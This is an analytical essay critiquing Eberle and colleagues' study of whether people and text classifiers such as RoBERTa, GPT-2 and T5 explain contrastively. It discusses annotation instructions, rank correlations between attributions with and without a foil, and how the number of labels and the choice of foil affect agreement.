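Jacovi and colleagues claim that people intuitively produce and interpret explanations contrastively. Eberle and colleagues tested the claim about how people produce explanations. They took 100 biographies of people in five medical occupations and had three annotators mark the words that answered a question like "why is this person described as a surgeon?". Annotators in a second condition answered "why a surgeon rather than a physician?", or a similar question about another pair of occupations.

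People marked four words on average when asked the contrastive question, instead of eight. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil, presumably because physicians have one too. But annotators' selections agreed about as well across the two conditions as within each one. Explanations computed from the classifiers also matched the human selections about equally well with and without a foil. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default.

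The instructions make that conclusion less certain. Annotators given the ordinary question had already read a list of the five occupations, so they may have been contrasting the person's occupation with the other four without being asked to. In van Fraassen's terms, the list supplied a contrast class. The guidelines for the contrastive question also told people to leave out words that supported the other occupation, which probably accounts for some of the reduction from eight words to four. The contrastive condition also had an extra screening stage, which excluded annotators who disagreed too often with the others in a trial.

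For the models, Eberle and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between explanations with and without a foil. The table gives the range over three sizes of each model.

| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

They describe these as high correlations overall, but some correlation is inevitable because S(t) and S(t) − S(f) both contain the fact's scores. If the fact's and foil's scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would still be about 0.7 (1/√2). The results for GPT-2 are close to that figure, so they are not evidence that the foil made little difference. RoBERTa's correlation is higher, as it would be if the foil's scores were small or tended to be the reverse of the fact's. The lower values for T5 suggest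 that its facts and foils relied on many of the same words, whose scores the subtraction removed.

A short list of labels can explain some of this agreement. As with two classes, training tends to keep the sum of a classifier's logits close to zero. If the logits of K labels do sum to zero, then

z(t) = (1/K) × [sum over j of (z(t) − z(j))]

The fact's logit is then the average of its contrasts with all the labels, including itself, for which the contrast is zero. With five labels, the contrast with any one foil is one of the four other contrasts in the average. An ordinary explanation of such a classifier is therefore already largely contrastive.

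T5 is an informative exception because it writes the label as text. Its logits cover a whole vocabulary, and many words in a biography could raise the logits of every occupation together. These words would matter in an ordinary explanation, but their effects would cancel in a contrastive one. The same applies to a model that writes "barking", and Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for models that generate text. But T5 differs from the other models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger vocabulary.

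The number of labels can't be the only factor in how closely the two kinds of explanation agree. For RoBERTa, they agreed more closely when there were eight classes of animal than when there were five occupations. The animals were easier to classify, with accuracies of about 98% compared with 87% to 90% for the occupations, and Eberle and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was more certain.

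The choice of foil probably matters as well. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that some of the occupations, such as dentist and psychologist, are very different. If the foil for a dentist is a psychologist, nearly every word about teeth will count in the explanation with or without the foil. A surgeon has much more in common with a physician, so using physician as the foil should remove more words from the explanation. But they don't say how the annotators' foils were chosen, or report how much the explanation of one biography changed from one foil to another. To separate the effect of the foil from that of the number of labels, one would have to keep the biography and the classifier the same and use each of the other four occupations as the foil in turn.
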